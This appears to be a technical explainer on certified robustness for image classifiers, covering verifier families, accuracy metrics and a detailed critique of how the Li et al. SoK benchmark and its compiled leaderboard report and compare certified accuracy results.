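# Comparing Certified Robustness Results: Benchmarks, Leaderboards and Reported Numbers

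## What a robustness certificate says and how it is scored

In certified robustness, a field of machine learning, researchers prove that no change to a given input below a stated size can turn a classifier's correct answer into a wrong one. The field developed in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier err. Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could use such inputs to evade support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples", as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

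Early defences were empirical. Researchers trained a network on adversarial examples, or filtered its inputs, and then tested it against the attacks known at the time. Stronger attacks broke many of these defences. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that such tests show at most that a particular attack found no adversarial example. A certified defence instead provides a proof of robustness. Papers summarise thousands of these proofs as one percentage, and readers then compare percentages from different papers, often without checking that they measure the same thing.

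### Threat model, radius and certificate

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020; final version 2023), a systematisation of the field, states the problem in general form. A network f computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. For an input x₀ with true label y₀, the threat model is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may submit, usually every x within a radius ε of x₀ in some norm. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any coordinate, so the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes.

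A radius means little unless the reader knows which norm it uses. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to two of its 255 steps. According to Cohen and colleagues, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 steps, a hundred pixels by 25 each, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

A certificate is a proof that the network's answer on x₀ stays correct for every x in the threat model. It covers all attacks, including those not yet invented, but only for that network, input and set of changes. Usage varies between papers. Brau and colleagues, for instance, use "certificate" for the radius itself and require only that the answer stay the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified. Scoring excludes these cases by counting only correctly classified inputs.

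To verify an input is to solve a minimisation problem. For each wrong class y′, find the smallest margin between the true class and y′ anywhere in the allowed region:

M(y₀, y′) = min f(x)_y₀ − f(x)_y′, over all x within ε of x₀.

If M is positive for every wrong class, the true class has the highest score everywhere in the region and the input has a certificate. Checking this on a ten-class dataset takes nine minimisations per input.

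### Soundness, completeness and error probability

Finding the exact minimum is hard. For networks built from ReLU units, which are common and compute max(z, 0), the decision problem is NP-complete. Many verifiers therefore compute a lower bound, a number that the true minimum cannot fall below. A positive lower bound proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

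A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has a counterexample, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every robust input. A certificate is a guarantee only if the verifier is sound, and a method that is sound in theory can be unsound when implemented. Li and colleagues note that floating-point rounding has made some complete verifiers unsound. A complete verifier stopped after 1,000 seconds may return "unknown", just as an incomplete one would.

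Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a certificate usually depends on the verifier's own computation. In the annual verifier competition, the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

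Certificates also differ in how certain they are. A deterministic certificate is a proof, while a probabilistic one comes from a random sampling procedure that certifies a non-robust input with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001. This error probability applies to each input separately, so the expected number of false certificates on a test set of 10,000 images is at most ten, which is small compared with the usual gaps between methods.

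### Four families of methods

Bound propagation passes a description of all the allowed inputs through the network, layer by layer. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), uses one interval per value. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) works through the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The sum lies in [−2, 2], the ReLU turns this into [0, 2], and subtracting from 2 gives y in [0, 2]. The lower bound is exact here, since x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives y = 0. IBP stops being exact once two parts of the network depend on the same inputs. Suppose z₁ and z₂ both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the output is 2 + z₁ − z₂. The true output is always 2, but IBP ignores the fact that z₁ and z₂ are always equal and returns [0, 4]. If the output is a margin, a certificate needs a lower bound above 0, so IBP just fails to certify it. Tighter methods enclose each ReLU between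 straight lines, which keeps part of the dependence. The tightest such enclosure of single units raises the lower bound here to 1. IBP is loose on ordinary networks but takes only about as much compute as running the network itself. It does much better on networks trained with the IBP bound, an approach that Gowal and colleagues developed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018).

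Branch-and-bound removes the remaining looseness by splitting into cases. The verifier first quickly computes lower and upper bounds on the margin. If the lower bound is positive, it certifies the input and stops. If the upper bound is zero or less, the input cannot be certified and it also stops. Otherwise it picks a ReLU whose input can take either sign and considers each sign separately, which makes that unit linear in each case. In the toy example, either x₁ + x₂ is negative and both units output 0, or it is non-negative and both output x₁ + x₂, which cancels. Both cases give exactly 2. Once every undecided unit has a fixed sign, the problem is an ordinary linear program, so the method is complete, but the number of cases can double with each split. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines branch-and-bound with bound propagation on graphics processors. Li and colleagues report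 that complete verifiers could handle around 100,000 neurons within minutes if training had favoured certification, and around 10,000 otherwise.

Lipschitz methods certify a radius by bounding how fast the network's scores can change. If the scores change by at most L times the change in the input, the certified ℓ2 radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the radius is about 0.35, and computing it takes a single pass through the network. A tight L is hard to find, because multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid bound but usually one that is much too large. Ten layers with constant 2 give L = 1,024, which shrinks the radius in this example to about 0.0003. Designers of Lipschitz networks avoid this by building every layer with constant 1 and training for large gaps.

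Randomised smoothing changes the classifier as well as the proof. Start from any base classifier, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, and answer with the class that the base classifier returns most often. Let p_A be the probability of that class on a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues prove that when p_A exceeds one half the smoothed answer cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

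R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The argument asks which base classifier, among all those consistent with p_A, would suffer most from a shift of length d. It turns out to be one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift, and its probability of returning the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). This stays above one half exactly while d is below R. With σ = 0.5, a p_A of 0.9 certifies a radius of 0.64 and a p_A of 0.99 certifies 1.16. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to obtain a lower confidence bound on p_A, and it abstains if that bound is not above one half. The sampling makes the certificate probabilistic, and the certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier, with no guarantee for the base network underneath.

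### Certified, attack and natural accuracy

Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specific attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which the verifier produces a certificate at the stated radius. The quantity of real interest is a fourth one, true robust accuracy: the share of inputs that are correct and have no counterexample at all. For one network, one test set and one threat model, the four always fall in the same order:

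certified ≤ true robust ≤ attack ≤ natural.

Certified accuracy is at most robust accuracy because a sound verifier certifies only robust inputs (for smoothing, up to the error probability α). Robust accuracy is at most accuracy under attack because an attack can miss counterexamples, but any it finds are real. Accuracy under attack is at most clean accuracy because the attacker can leave the input unchanged.

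The names of these figures vary more between papers than their order does. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports "AutoAttack accuracy", named after a widely used set of attacks, and Mao and colleagues call the same kind of figure "adversarial accuracy". In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), however, "empirical robust accuracy" and "robust accuracy" both mean the verified share, which is the lower bound. Anyone who copies a column headed "robust accuracy" into a comparison therefore has to check whether it gives a lower or an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

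A certified accuracy can be low because the network is fragile or because the verifier is too weak to prove that the network is robust. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of the second cause. It reports results from three incomplete verifiers on the same small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at ℓ∞ radius 0.1. The verifier based on linear programming certified 12.31% of inputs, the paper's own method 52.31%, and one based on semidefinite programming 86.15%. Under a gradient-based attack, the network still classified 90% of inputs correctly. The higher scores mostly required more computation. The semidefinite verifier took about 329 minutes per image, compared with 0.31 minutes for the paper's method.

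Mao and colleagues report a starker example on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. They trained a network on adversarial examples without trying to make it easy to certify. Its natural accuracy is 88.67% and its attack accuracy is 72.41%. They report its certified accuracy as approximately zero, although their verifier is complete. According to a footnote, this is because the verifier certified none of the first ten inputs within 1,000 seconds each. Taken alone, that result is compatible with a certifiable share as high as a quarter. But the same thing happened with all ten adversarially trained networks in the benchmark, across three datasets, so the near-zero figure is probably a fair summary of what that verifier can do in that time.

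The adversarially trained network's certified accuracy of roughly zero is a poor summary of its robustness, because its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from there to 72.41%. A network with the same architecture from the same benchmark, trained with a method called MTL-IBP that mixes adversarial examples with the IBP bound, has 78.82% natural, 67.69% attack and 64.41% certified accuracy. Its true robust accuracy is therefore known to within about three points. The MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy is 64 points higher, but we can't tell from these numbers which network an ideal attacker would fool less often, because the adversarially trained network's interval extends both below and above the MTL-IBP network's. The demonstrated benefit of MTL-IBP is proof of robustness, and it comes with natural accuracy almost ten points lower. Brau and colleagues point out that a network can be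 robust without being certifiable, and that a linear classifier is trivially certifiable but may have margins too small to be useful.

A complete verifier that finishes on every sample gives the exact robust accuracy on the test set. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake ran an exact solver on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units. It hit the time limit on 0.31% of samples, so the true robust accuracy on the test set is within 0.31 percentage points of the certified figure. Papers differ in what they print when a verifier does not finish. Where they could prove nothing within the time limit, Gowal and colleagues put a dash, and Mao and colleagues put approximately zero. A dash is less likely to be misread, because a zero looks like a measurement of the network.

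### Systematisation papers, benchmarks and leaderboards

In security research, a systematisation of knowledge (SoK) paper organises scattered results. In its 2027 call for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy asks for SoK papers that "evaluate, systematize, and contextualize existing knowledge". They should offer an important new viewpoint on an established area, support or challenge long-held beliefs with compelling evidence, or present a convincing and comprehensive new taxonomy. Surveys without such insights may be rejected without full review. The symposium accepts SoK papers for their treatment of existing work and their value to the community, and disregards any new results. It has published them since 2010, according to *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*, a site that collects them and lists the one by Li and colleagues under 2023.

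Those criteria do not require authors to repeat any measurements, so an SoK on certified robustness can contain two kinds of comparison. Authors can run all the methods themselves under one protocol, which is a rerun benchmark, or rank scores copied from the papers that reported them, which is a compiled leaderboard. The SoK by Li and colleagues contains both, and its leaderboard takes scores from peer-reviewed publications up to August 2022.

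A compiled leaderboard is easy to extend and can include methods that nobody else has the resources to run, but each row has its own network, verifier and time limit. Ordinary papers' results tables have the same problem. Mao and colleagues complain that researchers in certified training often quote rivals' numbers even though the verifier and the time allowed per input differ. A rerun benchmark removes those differences for the methods it includes, but its scores depend on how well its authors implemented and tuned other people's methods.

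## Building a benchmark by running every method under one protocol

Li and colleagues describe their SoK as the first large-scale benchmark of certified robustness for deep networks. They sorted the existing methods into a taxonomy, put the verifiers behind one software interface, trained a set of networks and ran every verifier on the same images, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. Anyone building a new comparison faces the same decisions. Each decision favours some methods over others, and the time limit mattered most in this benchmark.

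### The taxonomy

The taxonomy has four levels. The first separates complete from incomplete verifiers, and the second separates deterministic from probabilistic ones. Li and colleagues knew of no verifier that was both complete and probabilistic. The third level is the type of network. The complete verifiers work on feed-forward ReLU networks, some of the incomplete ones need a network with a small Lipschitz constant, and the probabilistic ones apply only to smoothed classifiers. The fourth level is the core method, such as branch-and-bound, semidefinite programming or linear relaxation, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines.

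The third level matters most for a comparison, because two verifiers are only comparable on a network that both can handle. Li and colleagues rank incomplete verifiers by tightness, which is how close the computed lower bound is to the true minimum margin. They use a scale of seven ranks for ordinary networks and a separate scale of four for smoothed classifiers, and they warn against comparing ranks across the two.

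The SoK ordered the lowest three of its seven ranks by its own test, the middle ones by mathematical proofs, and the top ones by experiments in other papers. Semidefinite programming has the second-highest rank, yet it certified nothing in the SoK's own test.

### The toolbox, and why smoothing has a separate test

The software is *VeriGauge*, a toolbox from Li and colleagues' group, the Secure Learning Lab at the University of Illinois. It wraps five existing codebases and adds the group's own versions of a few verifiers. Li and colleagues generally used the original code where it had been released, and otherwise wrote their own and optimised it to match the published performance. Every verifier has the same two functions. One takes an image, its label, a norm and a radius, and returns true or false. The other searches for the largest radius at which the first returns true.

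This makes it easy to run many verifiers on one network, but a true-or-false answer loses information. "False" can mean that the verifier found a counterexample, that its bound was too loose, or that it ran out of time.

The toolbox contains no randomised smoothing. Li and colleagues tested it separately because deterministic and probabilistic certificates have different meanings and apply to different types of network. Running both on "the same network" would mean certifying two classifiers, the network itself and its smoothed version, which usually have different natural accuracies. Separate tests make sense for judging verifiers, but they are less helpful to someone who just wants the highest certified accuracy and would accept either kind of certificate. The SoK's leaderboard, by contrast, lists both kinds together.

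### The deterministic test

The deterministic test uses CIFAR-10 and seven architectures, three fully connected (FCNNa to FCNNc) and four convolutional (CNNa to CNNd). The SoK gives their sizes as 50 to about 200,000 neurons. The project's benchmark page, *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*, lists the exact counts, including 229,898 neurons for the largest network.

Li and colleagues trained each architecture twice for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, once with adversarial training and once with CROWN-IBP, which gave 14 networks. The adversarial training used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes small steps to increase the network's error. CROWN-IBP is a certified training method that minimises an upper bound on the worst-case error, computed partly with IBP and partly with CROWN, a linear relaxation.

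They then drew 100 test images at random and ran 17 verifiers on them at radius 8/255, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. They counted a timeout as a failure to certify. They measured attack accuracy with a 100-step PGD attack. The table shows some of the results. The numbers in brackets are mean running times in seconds per correctly classified image, taken from the benchmark page. "Adv." marks adversarial training and "cert." marks CROWN-IBP training.

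| | FCNNa adv. | FCNNb adv. | FCNNc cert. | CNNb cert. | CNNd adv. | CNNd cert. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 50 | 310 | 7,178 | 31,242 | 229,898 | 229,898 |
| Natural accuracy | 33% | 37% | 39% | 48% | 66% | 46% |
| Attack accuracy | 22% | 23% | 34% | 39% | 41% | 31% |
| MILP (complete) | 19% (3.34) | 1% (59.44) | 0% (58.94) | 36% (27.30) | 0% (60.00) | 0% (60.00) |
| AI2 (complete) | 19% (3.68) | 7% (47.08) | 22% (36.69) | 20% (37.84) | 0% (60.00) | 0% (60.00) |
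| LP-Full | 15% (1.02) | 6% (51.35) | 0% (60.00) | 0% (60.00) | 0% (60.00) | 0% (60.00) |
| CROWN | 15% (0.00) | 6% (0.01) | 22% (0.04) | 20% (0.46) | 0% (60.00) | 0% (60.00) |
| CROWN-IBP | 9% (0.00) | 0% (0.00) | 28% (0.01) | 31% (0.01) | 0% (0.01) | 25% (0.01) |
| IBP | 0% (0.00) | 0% (0.00) | 30% (0.01) | 35% (0.01) | 0% (0.01) | 28% (0.01) |
| SDPVerify | 0% (60.00) | 0% (60.00) | 0% (60.00) | 0% (60.00) | 0% (60.00) | 0% (60.00) |

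MILP encodes each ReLU exactly, as a choice between its two linear pieces, and gives the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. AI2 is a branch-and-bound verifier. LP-Full solves a linear program over the tightest straight-line enclosure of each ReLU, and SDPVerify uses semidefinite programming. The CROWN-IBP verifier combines the two kinds of bound in the same way as the training method of the same name.

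On the smallest network, the complete verifiers determined robust accuracy almost exactly. MILP averaged 3.34 seconds over 33 correctly classified images, about 110 seconds in total, so at most one image can have reached the time limit. The true robust accuracy on these 100 images is therefore 19% or 20%. The PGD attack gave an upper bound of 22%, so it missed counterexamples for at least two images. Li and colleagues conclude that complete verifiers are the best choice for relatively small models, but this network classifies only a third of the images correctly, so few people would want to certify it.

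With 310 neurons, MILP already certified only 1% of images within a minute each, while CROWN certified 6% in a hundredth of a second. The largest adversarially trained network had 66% natural accuracy and 41% accuracy under attack, but all 17 verifiers certified 0%.

### Which zeros come from the time limit

The full table has 238 certified accuracies, and 144 of them are 0%. The SoK notes that a zero means "too loose or too slow" but doesn't mark which. The running times on the benchmark page show the cause in most cases. For 97 of the zeros, the mean time was 60.00 seconds, so the verifier reached the time limit on essentially every image. For 30, the mean was below one second, so the verifier finished and its bounds were too loose. The other 17 lie in between and may have both causes.

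Some of the 97 must come from the time limit. On the CROWN-IBP-trained CNNb, with 60 seconds per image, IBP certified 35% of images and LP-Full certified none. Li and colleagues cite a proof that verifiers which bound each ReLU with linear inequalities, including IBP, are never tighter than linear programming over the tightest enclosure. Given enough time, LP-Full would therefore certify at least the same 35%. MILP, a complete verifier, scored 0% on the CROWN-IBP-trained CNNd, where IBP certified 28%, but it would eventually certify all of those images too. Ranking the methods' tightness by these scores would wrongly place IBP above LP-Full and MILP.

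The zeros on the adversarially trained CNNd are harder to explain. IBP and CROWN-IBP finished in 0.01 seconds, so they failed because their bounds were too loose. The other 15 verifiers used the full minute. More time would probably not have helped the linear relaxations among them much, because they also did badly on smaller adversarially trained networks where they did finish. CROWN took 0.33 seconds per image on CNNb and certified 1%. A verifier based on dual linear programs took 0.40 seconds on CNNc and certified nothing. The complete verifiers would eventually find the true robust accuracy, but after 60 seconds we know only that it lies between 0% and 41%. Mao and colleagues got no further on such networks with 1,000 seconds per image.

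A time of 60.00 seconds may also mean that the method crashed. CROWN needed 0.46 seconds per image on the CROWN-IBP-trained CNNb and 60.00 on CNNc, which has only twice as many neurons. The SoK estimates that CROWN's running time grows with the cube of a network's width, so doubling the width should multiply the time by about eight, to roughly four seconds. Op-Norm, which only multiplies one number per layer, made an even larger jump, from 0.03 seconds on CNNc to 60.00 on CNNd. Running out of memory would explain both jumps. *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* (Moulton, McCully and Hastings, 2024) describes an attempt to rerun the benchmark in which one process requested 18.5 GB of graphics memory. Li and colleagues used a 16 GB card for CIFAR-10. If memory was the cause, a longer time limit would not have let the methods finish.

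### The cost argument for 60 seconds

Li and colleagues justify the limit of 60 seconds per image by total running time. With 14 networks and 100 images per network, each verifier needs at most 84,000 seconds, or about a day. They started from the six-hour limit in the 2021 verifier competition and relaxed it to a day because they were testing several networks together. The total for around 20 methods and all their settings came to about two and a half months. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the printed table alone could take up to 16 days per verifier, or about nine months for all 17.

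That is a fair reason for a short limit, but the limit made some results predictable. The SoK reports that linear programming takes several hours to several days per image on a typical CIFAR-10 network, and semidefinite programming takes several hours to a day on a network with about a thousand neurons. Neither could score above zero within a minute on most of these networks. The semidefinite verifier that performed best in the comparison by Maleki and colleagues needed hours per image, so it would have scored 0% under this protocol.

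A 60-second limit also makes the results depend on the code, not just the method. CROWN and DeepPoly compute nearly the same bounds and had the same certified accuracy on 13 of the 14 networks. On the adversarially trained CNNb, however, CROWN took 0.33 seconds per image and DeepPoly took 38.23. Their certified accuracy differed only on the CROWN-IBP-trained CNNc, where DeepPoly barely finished within the limit on some images and certified 7%, while CROWN certified nothing. This difference probably comes from the software, since the two methods are so similar.

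The easiest fix is to report, for every network, the share of images certified, the share with a counterexample, and the share left unresolved. This needs no extra computation, and it would have let readers tell a weak network from a slow verifier without looking up running times.

### The choice of radius and metric

The printed table covers only radius 8/255, where many verifiers fail on adversarially trained networks. A larger radius leaves more ReLUs undecided, which loosens the bounds and multiplies the cases that a complete verifier has to check. The benchmark page also has results at 2/255, for networks trained at that radius. At 2/255, CROWN certifies 34% of images on the adversarially trained CNNa and 19% on CNNb, compared with 8% and 1% at 8/255. Every verifier still scores 0% on CNNd, but the printed table alone understates what linear relaxations can do for adversarially trained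 networks of moderate size.

Li and colleagues also measured the average radius that each verifier could certify, which separates methods that tie on certified accuracy. On the CROWN-IBP-trained FCNNa, MILP and CROWN both certify 27% of images, but MILP's average radius is 22.4/255 and CROWN's is 20.9/255. This measurement is harder on slow verifiers because the program has to find the radius by repeated trials within 120 seconds, starting at 0.25 (about 64/255) and halving the interval each time. A slow verifier can use all of that time on radii that no method could certify. On the CROWN-IBP-trained CNNb, MILP has the highest certified accuracy, 36% against 35% for IBP, but its average radius is 1.3/255 and IBP's is 18.8/255.

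### Pairing a network with its verifier

Each family of verifiers depends on a property that ordinary training doesn't produce. Linear relaxations need a network on which their bounds are tight, Lipschitz methods need a small Lipschitz constant, and smoothing needs a base classifier that answers correctly on noisy images. Certified training usually produces only one of these properties. Li and colleagues conclude that a network from certified training needs to be certified with the verifier it was trained for.

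This effect is strong for IBP, which certified 0% on all seven adversarially trained networks but between 25% and 38% on the same seven architectures trained with CROWN-IBP. Each of the CROWN-IBP results was within four percentage points of the attack accuracy, so no verifier could have certified much more on those networks.

IBP even certified more than CROWN on these networks, although CROWN is normally the tighter method. IBP scored 30% and CROWN 22% on FCNNc, and IBP scored 35% and CROWN 20% on CNNb. Both verifiers finished in under half a second, so the time limit didn't affect these scores. The benchmark page shows a larger gap on MNIST at radius 0.3. On a CNNa trained with CROWN-IBP, IBP and MILP both certified 88% of images, while CROWN certified 40%.

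This happens because CROWN replaces the lower side of each ReLU with a single straight line. Suppose a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 2. IBP bounds the output between 0 and 2, which is exact for that unit. If CROWN uses the line y = x as its lower bound, it allows outputs down to −1, which the unit can never produce. But CROWN also tracks how the output depends on the input, and on most networks this tightens the final bounds more than the lower line loosens them. Training with IBP makes the plain intervals tight, so tracking the dependence helps less, and the looser lower bound can outweigh that benefit. LP-Full avoids this problem by keeping both lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, but it is far slower.

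Some of the zeros in the table are weak evidence for pairing. The benchmark page uses the CROWN-IBP-trained CNNd as its example, because IBP and CROWN-IBP certified 28% and 25% there while the other 15 approaches failed. But 14 of those 15 used the full minute on every image, so they may have failed for lack of time rather than because of a mismatch. CNNb is better evidence, because CROWN finished there and still certified far less than IBP.

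The choice of training methods also determined which verifiers could do well. CROWN-IBP was the only certified training method in the deterministic test, and it suits IBP. Op-Norm, which uses the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, scored 0% on all 14 networks. According to the SoK, this kind of bound gives useful certificates only when training keeps the constant small, and then only in the ℓ2 norm. Li and colleagues tested it in the ℓ∞ norm on networks without such training. The zeros are correct, but they are weak evidence about Lipschitz methods as a defence. The test included no Lipschitz networks, even though one had the highest score at this radius in the SoK's own leaderboard.

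A benchmark that compares verifiers should fix the networks and state how they were trained, since the ranking may hold only for networks of that kind. One that compares defences should pair each training method with the verifier that suits it and treat the pair as one entry. If all the networks shared a single verifier, the ranking of training methods would partly reflect how well each one suits that verifier.

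### The smoothing test

For randomised smoothing, Li and colleagues drew 500 test images. They used 1,000 noisy copies of each to pick the top class and N = 100,000 more for the certificate, with α = 0.001. In each comparison, they varied either the training method or the proof and kept the other fixed. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four ℓ2 radii.

| Network | Proof | Training | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
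|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet 40-2 | Differential privacy | Noisy images | 34.2% | 14.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet 40-2 | f-divergence | Noisy images | 62.2% | 41.8% | 19.2% | 11.4% |
| Wide ResNet 40-2 | Neyman–Pearson | Noisy images | 68.8% | 46.8% | 25.4% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-110 | Neyman–Pearson | Noisy images | 61.2% | 43.2% | 22.4% | 14.0% |
| ResNet-110 | Neyman–Pearson | MACER | 68.8% | 52.6% | 33.0% | 25.0% |
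| ResNet-110 | Neyman–Pearson | Adversarial | 73.0% | 57.8% | 37.2% | 28.2% |
| ResNet-110 | Neyman–Pearson | Adversarial with pretraining | 81.8% | 62.6% | 37.2% | 30.2% |

Cohen and colleagues derived their radius formula from the Neyman–Pearson argument. The first three rows use the same architecture, training method and noise distribution, so the differences should come from the mathematics. The ranking was expected, since others had already proved that the Neyman–Pearson bound is the tightest possible from class probabilities alone, but the test also measures the size of the gap. At radius 0.25, the Neyman–Pearson proof certifies twice as many images as the one from differential privacy.

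The remaining rows use the same proof with different training methods. MACER trains the network to increase its certified radius directly, while adversarial training uses attacks on the smoothed classifier. Adversarial training beats training on plain noisy images by about 12 percentage points at radius 0.25 and 14 at radius 1.50. Pretraining adds almost nine more points at the smallest radius but none at 1.00.

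The reliability of this second comparison depends on the hyperparameter tuning, and the two descriptions of it conflict. The SoK reports using the default hyperparameters from each method's own paper, while the benchmark page reports tuning them "to achieve the best performance for each approach". Both give the same numbers. Default settings favour methods that were originally tested on a network similar to the benchmark's. Tuning removes that advantage only if every method gets the same effort, and the page doesn't report how many settings were tried. The gap between MACER and adversarial training may therefore be partly due to the settings.

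The fixed N treats all the methods alike and leaves no ambiguous timeouts. As a result, though, the test doesn't measure speed, and the benchmark page gives no running times for smoothing. The two tests therefore don't show whether smoothing or a deterministic verifier gives more certificates for the same amount of computation.

The choice of norm also affects how methods compare. Li and colleagues obtained their ℓ∞ results for smoothing by dividing the certified ℓ2 radius by the square root of the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74. Their adversarially trained smoothed classifier certified 65.0% of images at 2/255 but only 25.4% at 8/255. ImageNet images have 150,528 values after resizing, so even 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.52. The best smoothed classifier on ImageNet fell from 38.2% at 1/255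 to 4.6% at 4/255. A benchmark that used only the ℓ∞ norm would therefore make smoothing look weak on large images, but switching entirely to ℓ2 would leave out the setting that most deterministic verifiers were built for.

### Rerunning the benchmark

Results from a shared toolbox can still be hard for other researchers to check. Moulton and colleagues tried in 2024 and mostly failed. The code needed a version of TensorFlow that runs only on Python 3.7 or older, and it could not use their current graphics card, so they found an older machine with a GTX 1080. The process then ran out of main memory and, after they added 64 GB of swap space, out of graphics memory. They eventually got 16 tests more or less running and noted slight discrepancies in the results.

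They looked most closely at k-ReLU, a verifier that bounds several units together, on the MNIST version of FCNNc, because it was the first test that worked. The choice was unlucky because, in the original results, k-ReLU scored 0% on that architecture at every radius and used the full 60 seconds each time. Reproducing this result would show only that the verifier is still too slow.

Moulton and colleagues recommend that authors publish software containers, which preserve the exact version of every library. Saving the result for each image would also help, because others could then count timeouts or change the scoring rule without running anything. The Secure Learning Lab included its raw experimental data in the toolbox, so the data should remain usable after the code stops working.

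## Reading a leaderboard compiled from published papers

The benchmark by Li and colleagues took about two and a half months of computing time, but the leaderboard on the same website needs almost none because nobody reruns the methods it lists. Anyone who finds a higher certified accuracy in a paper can add a line to a data file and ask the maintainers to accept it. The maintainers offer the leaderboard as a record of progress and a guide for choosing a method, but they point out that it doesn't directly compare training methods or verifiers, since every score depends on both.

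The printed version in the SoK gives the five highest scores in each setting, all from peer-reviewed papers. The online version also includes preprints, set in grey, and has 151 rows in 18 tables, one for each combination of dataset, norm and radius. A probabilistic certificate qualifies only if its confidence is at least 99.9% (α ≤ 0.001). Each row gives the paper's title, the score, the type of certificate, the venue and sometimes a comment. There is no column for natural accuracy, the network, the verifier, the time limit or the number of test images, so a reader usually has to open the paper to find these.

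### How current the leaderboard is

The leaderboard's newest peer-reviewed entries come from ICLR, a machine learning conference held in May 2024. Two papers from 2026 show some of what it is missing. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, which combines the IBP bound with training the network to match, on attacked images, the output of an adversarially trained "teacher" network on the clean ones. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales a Lipschitz network to two billion parameters. The table compares the certified accuracy reported in both papers with the best deterministic scores on the leaderboard. A dagger marks training on extra, artificially generated images.

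| Setting | Leaderboard | 2026 papers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 98.43% | 98.53% (AD-CERT) |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 94.02% | 93.98% (AD-CERT) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 63.78% | 65.08% (AD-CERT) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 41.78%† | 35.84% (AD-CERT) |
| Tiny ImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 26.39% | 28.19% (AD-CERT) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 78.1%† | 81.7%† (LipNeXt) |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | 14.20% | 22.4% (LipNeXt) |

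The leaderboard is behind published results in five of the seven settings. The gap is largest on ImageNet, but LipNeXt would rank below all eleven smoothing entries in that table, the lowest of which has a certified accuracy of 39%.

The leaderboard is still useful on MNIST at radius 0.3 because its top entry is missing from the comparison table in the AD-CERT paper. That entry dates from 2021 and is slightly ahead of AD-CERT. The paper claims the state of the art only among ReLU networks, and the leaderboard doesn't record which networks use ReLU, so the entry doesn't necessarily contradict the claim, but anyone checking the claim would want to know about it.

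New rows depend on people submitting them. The listed contributors include Alessandro De Palma and Zifan Wang, who both co-wrote papers that rank first in a table. There is nothing wrong with that, but a method may never appear if its authors don't submit it, so its absence is not evidence that its score was too low.

### Where the scores come from

Contributors read 13 of the 151 scores off figures in the papers, including eight in the ℓ1 tables. This can easily introduce an error of one percentage point. Such an error hardly matters for a score of 60%, but one of these entries, on CIFAR-10 at ℓ1 radius 2.0, has a score of only 5%, so one point is a fifth of it.

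Scores copied from tables can change too. An older edition of the leaderboard, mostly from 2020, is still online as AI-secure's *Provable Training and Verification Approaches Towards Robust Neural Networks*. For ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 1.0, it lists MACER and the adversarially trained smoothed classifiers of Salman and colleagues joint first with 43%. Consistency regularisation, by Jeong and colleagues, has 41%, and Cohen and colleagues' original smoothing has 37%. The current edition lists Salman and colleagues at 45%, Jeong and colleagues at 44%, MACER at 43% and Cohen and colleagues at 39%, so Jeong and colleagues have overtaken MACER. Neither edition explains the changes. Researchers may have added results before publication, or a contributor may have copied a different row. The 39% for Cohen and colleagues now comes from a figure.

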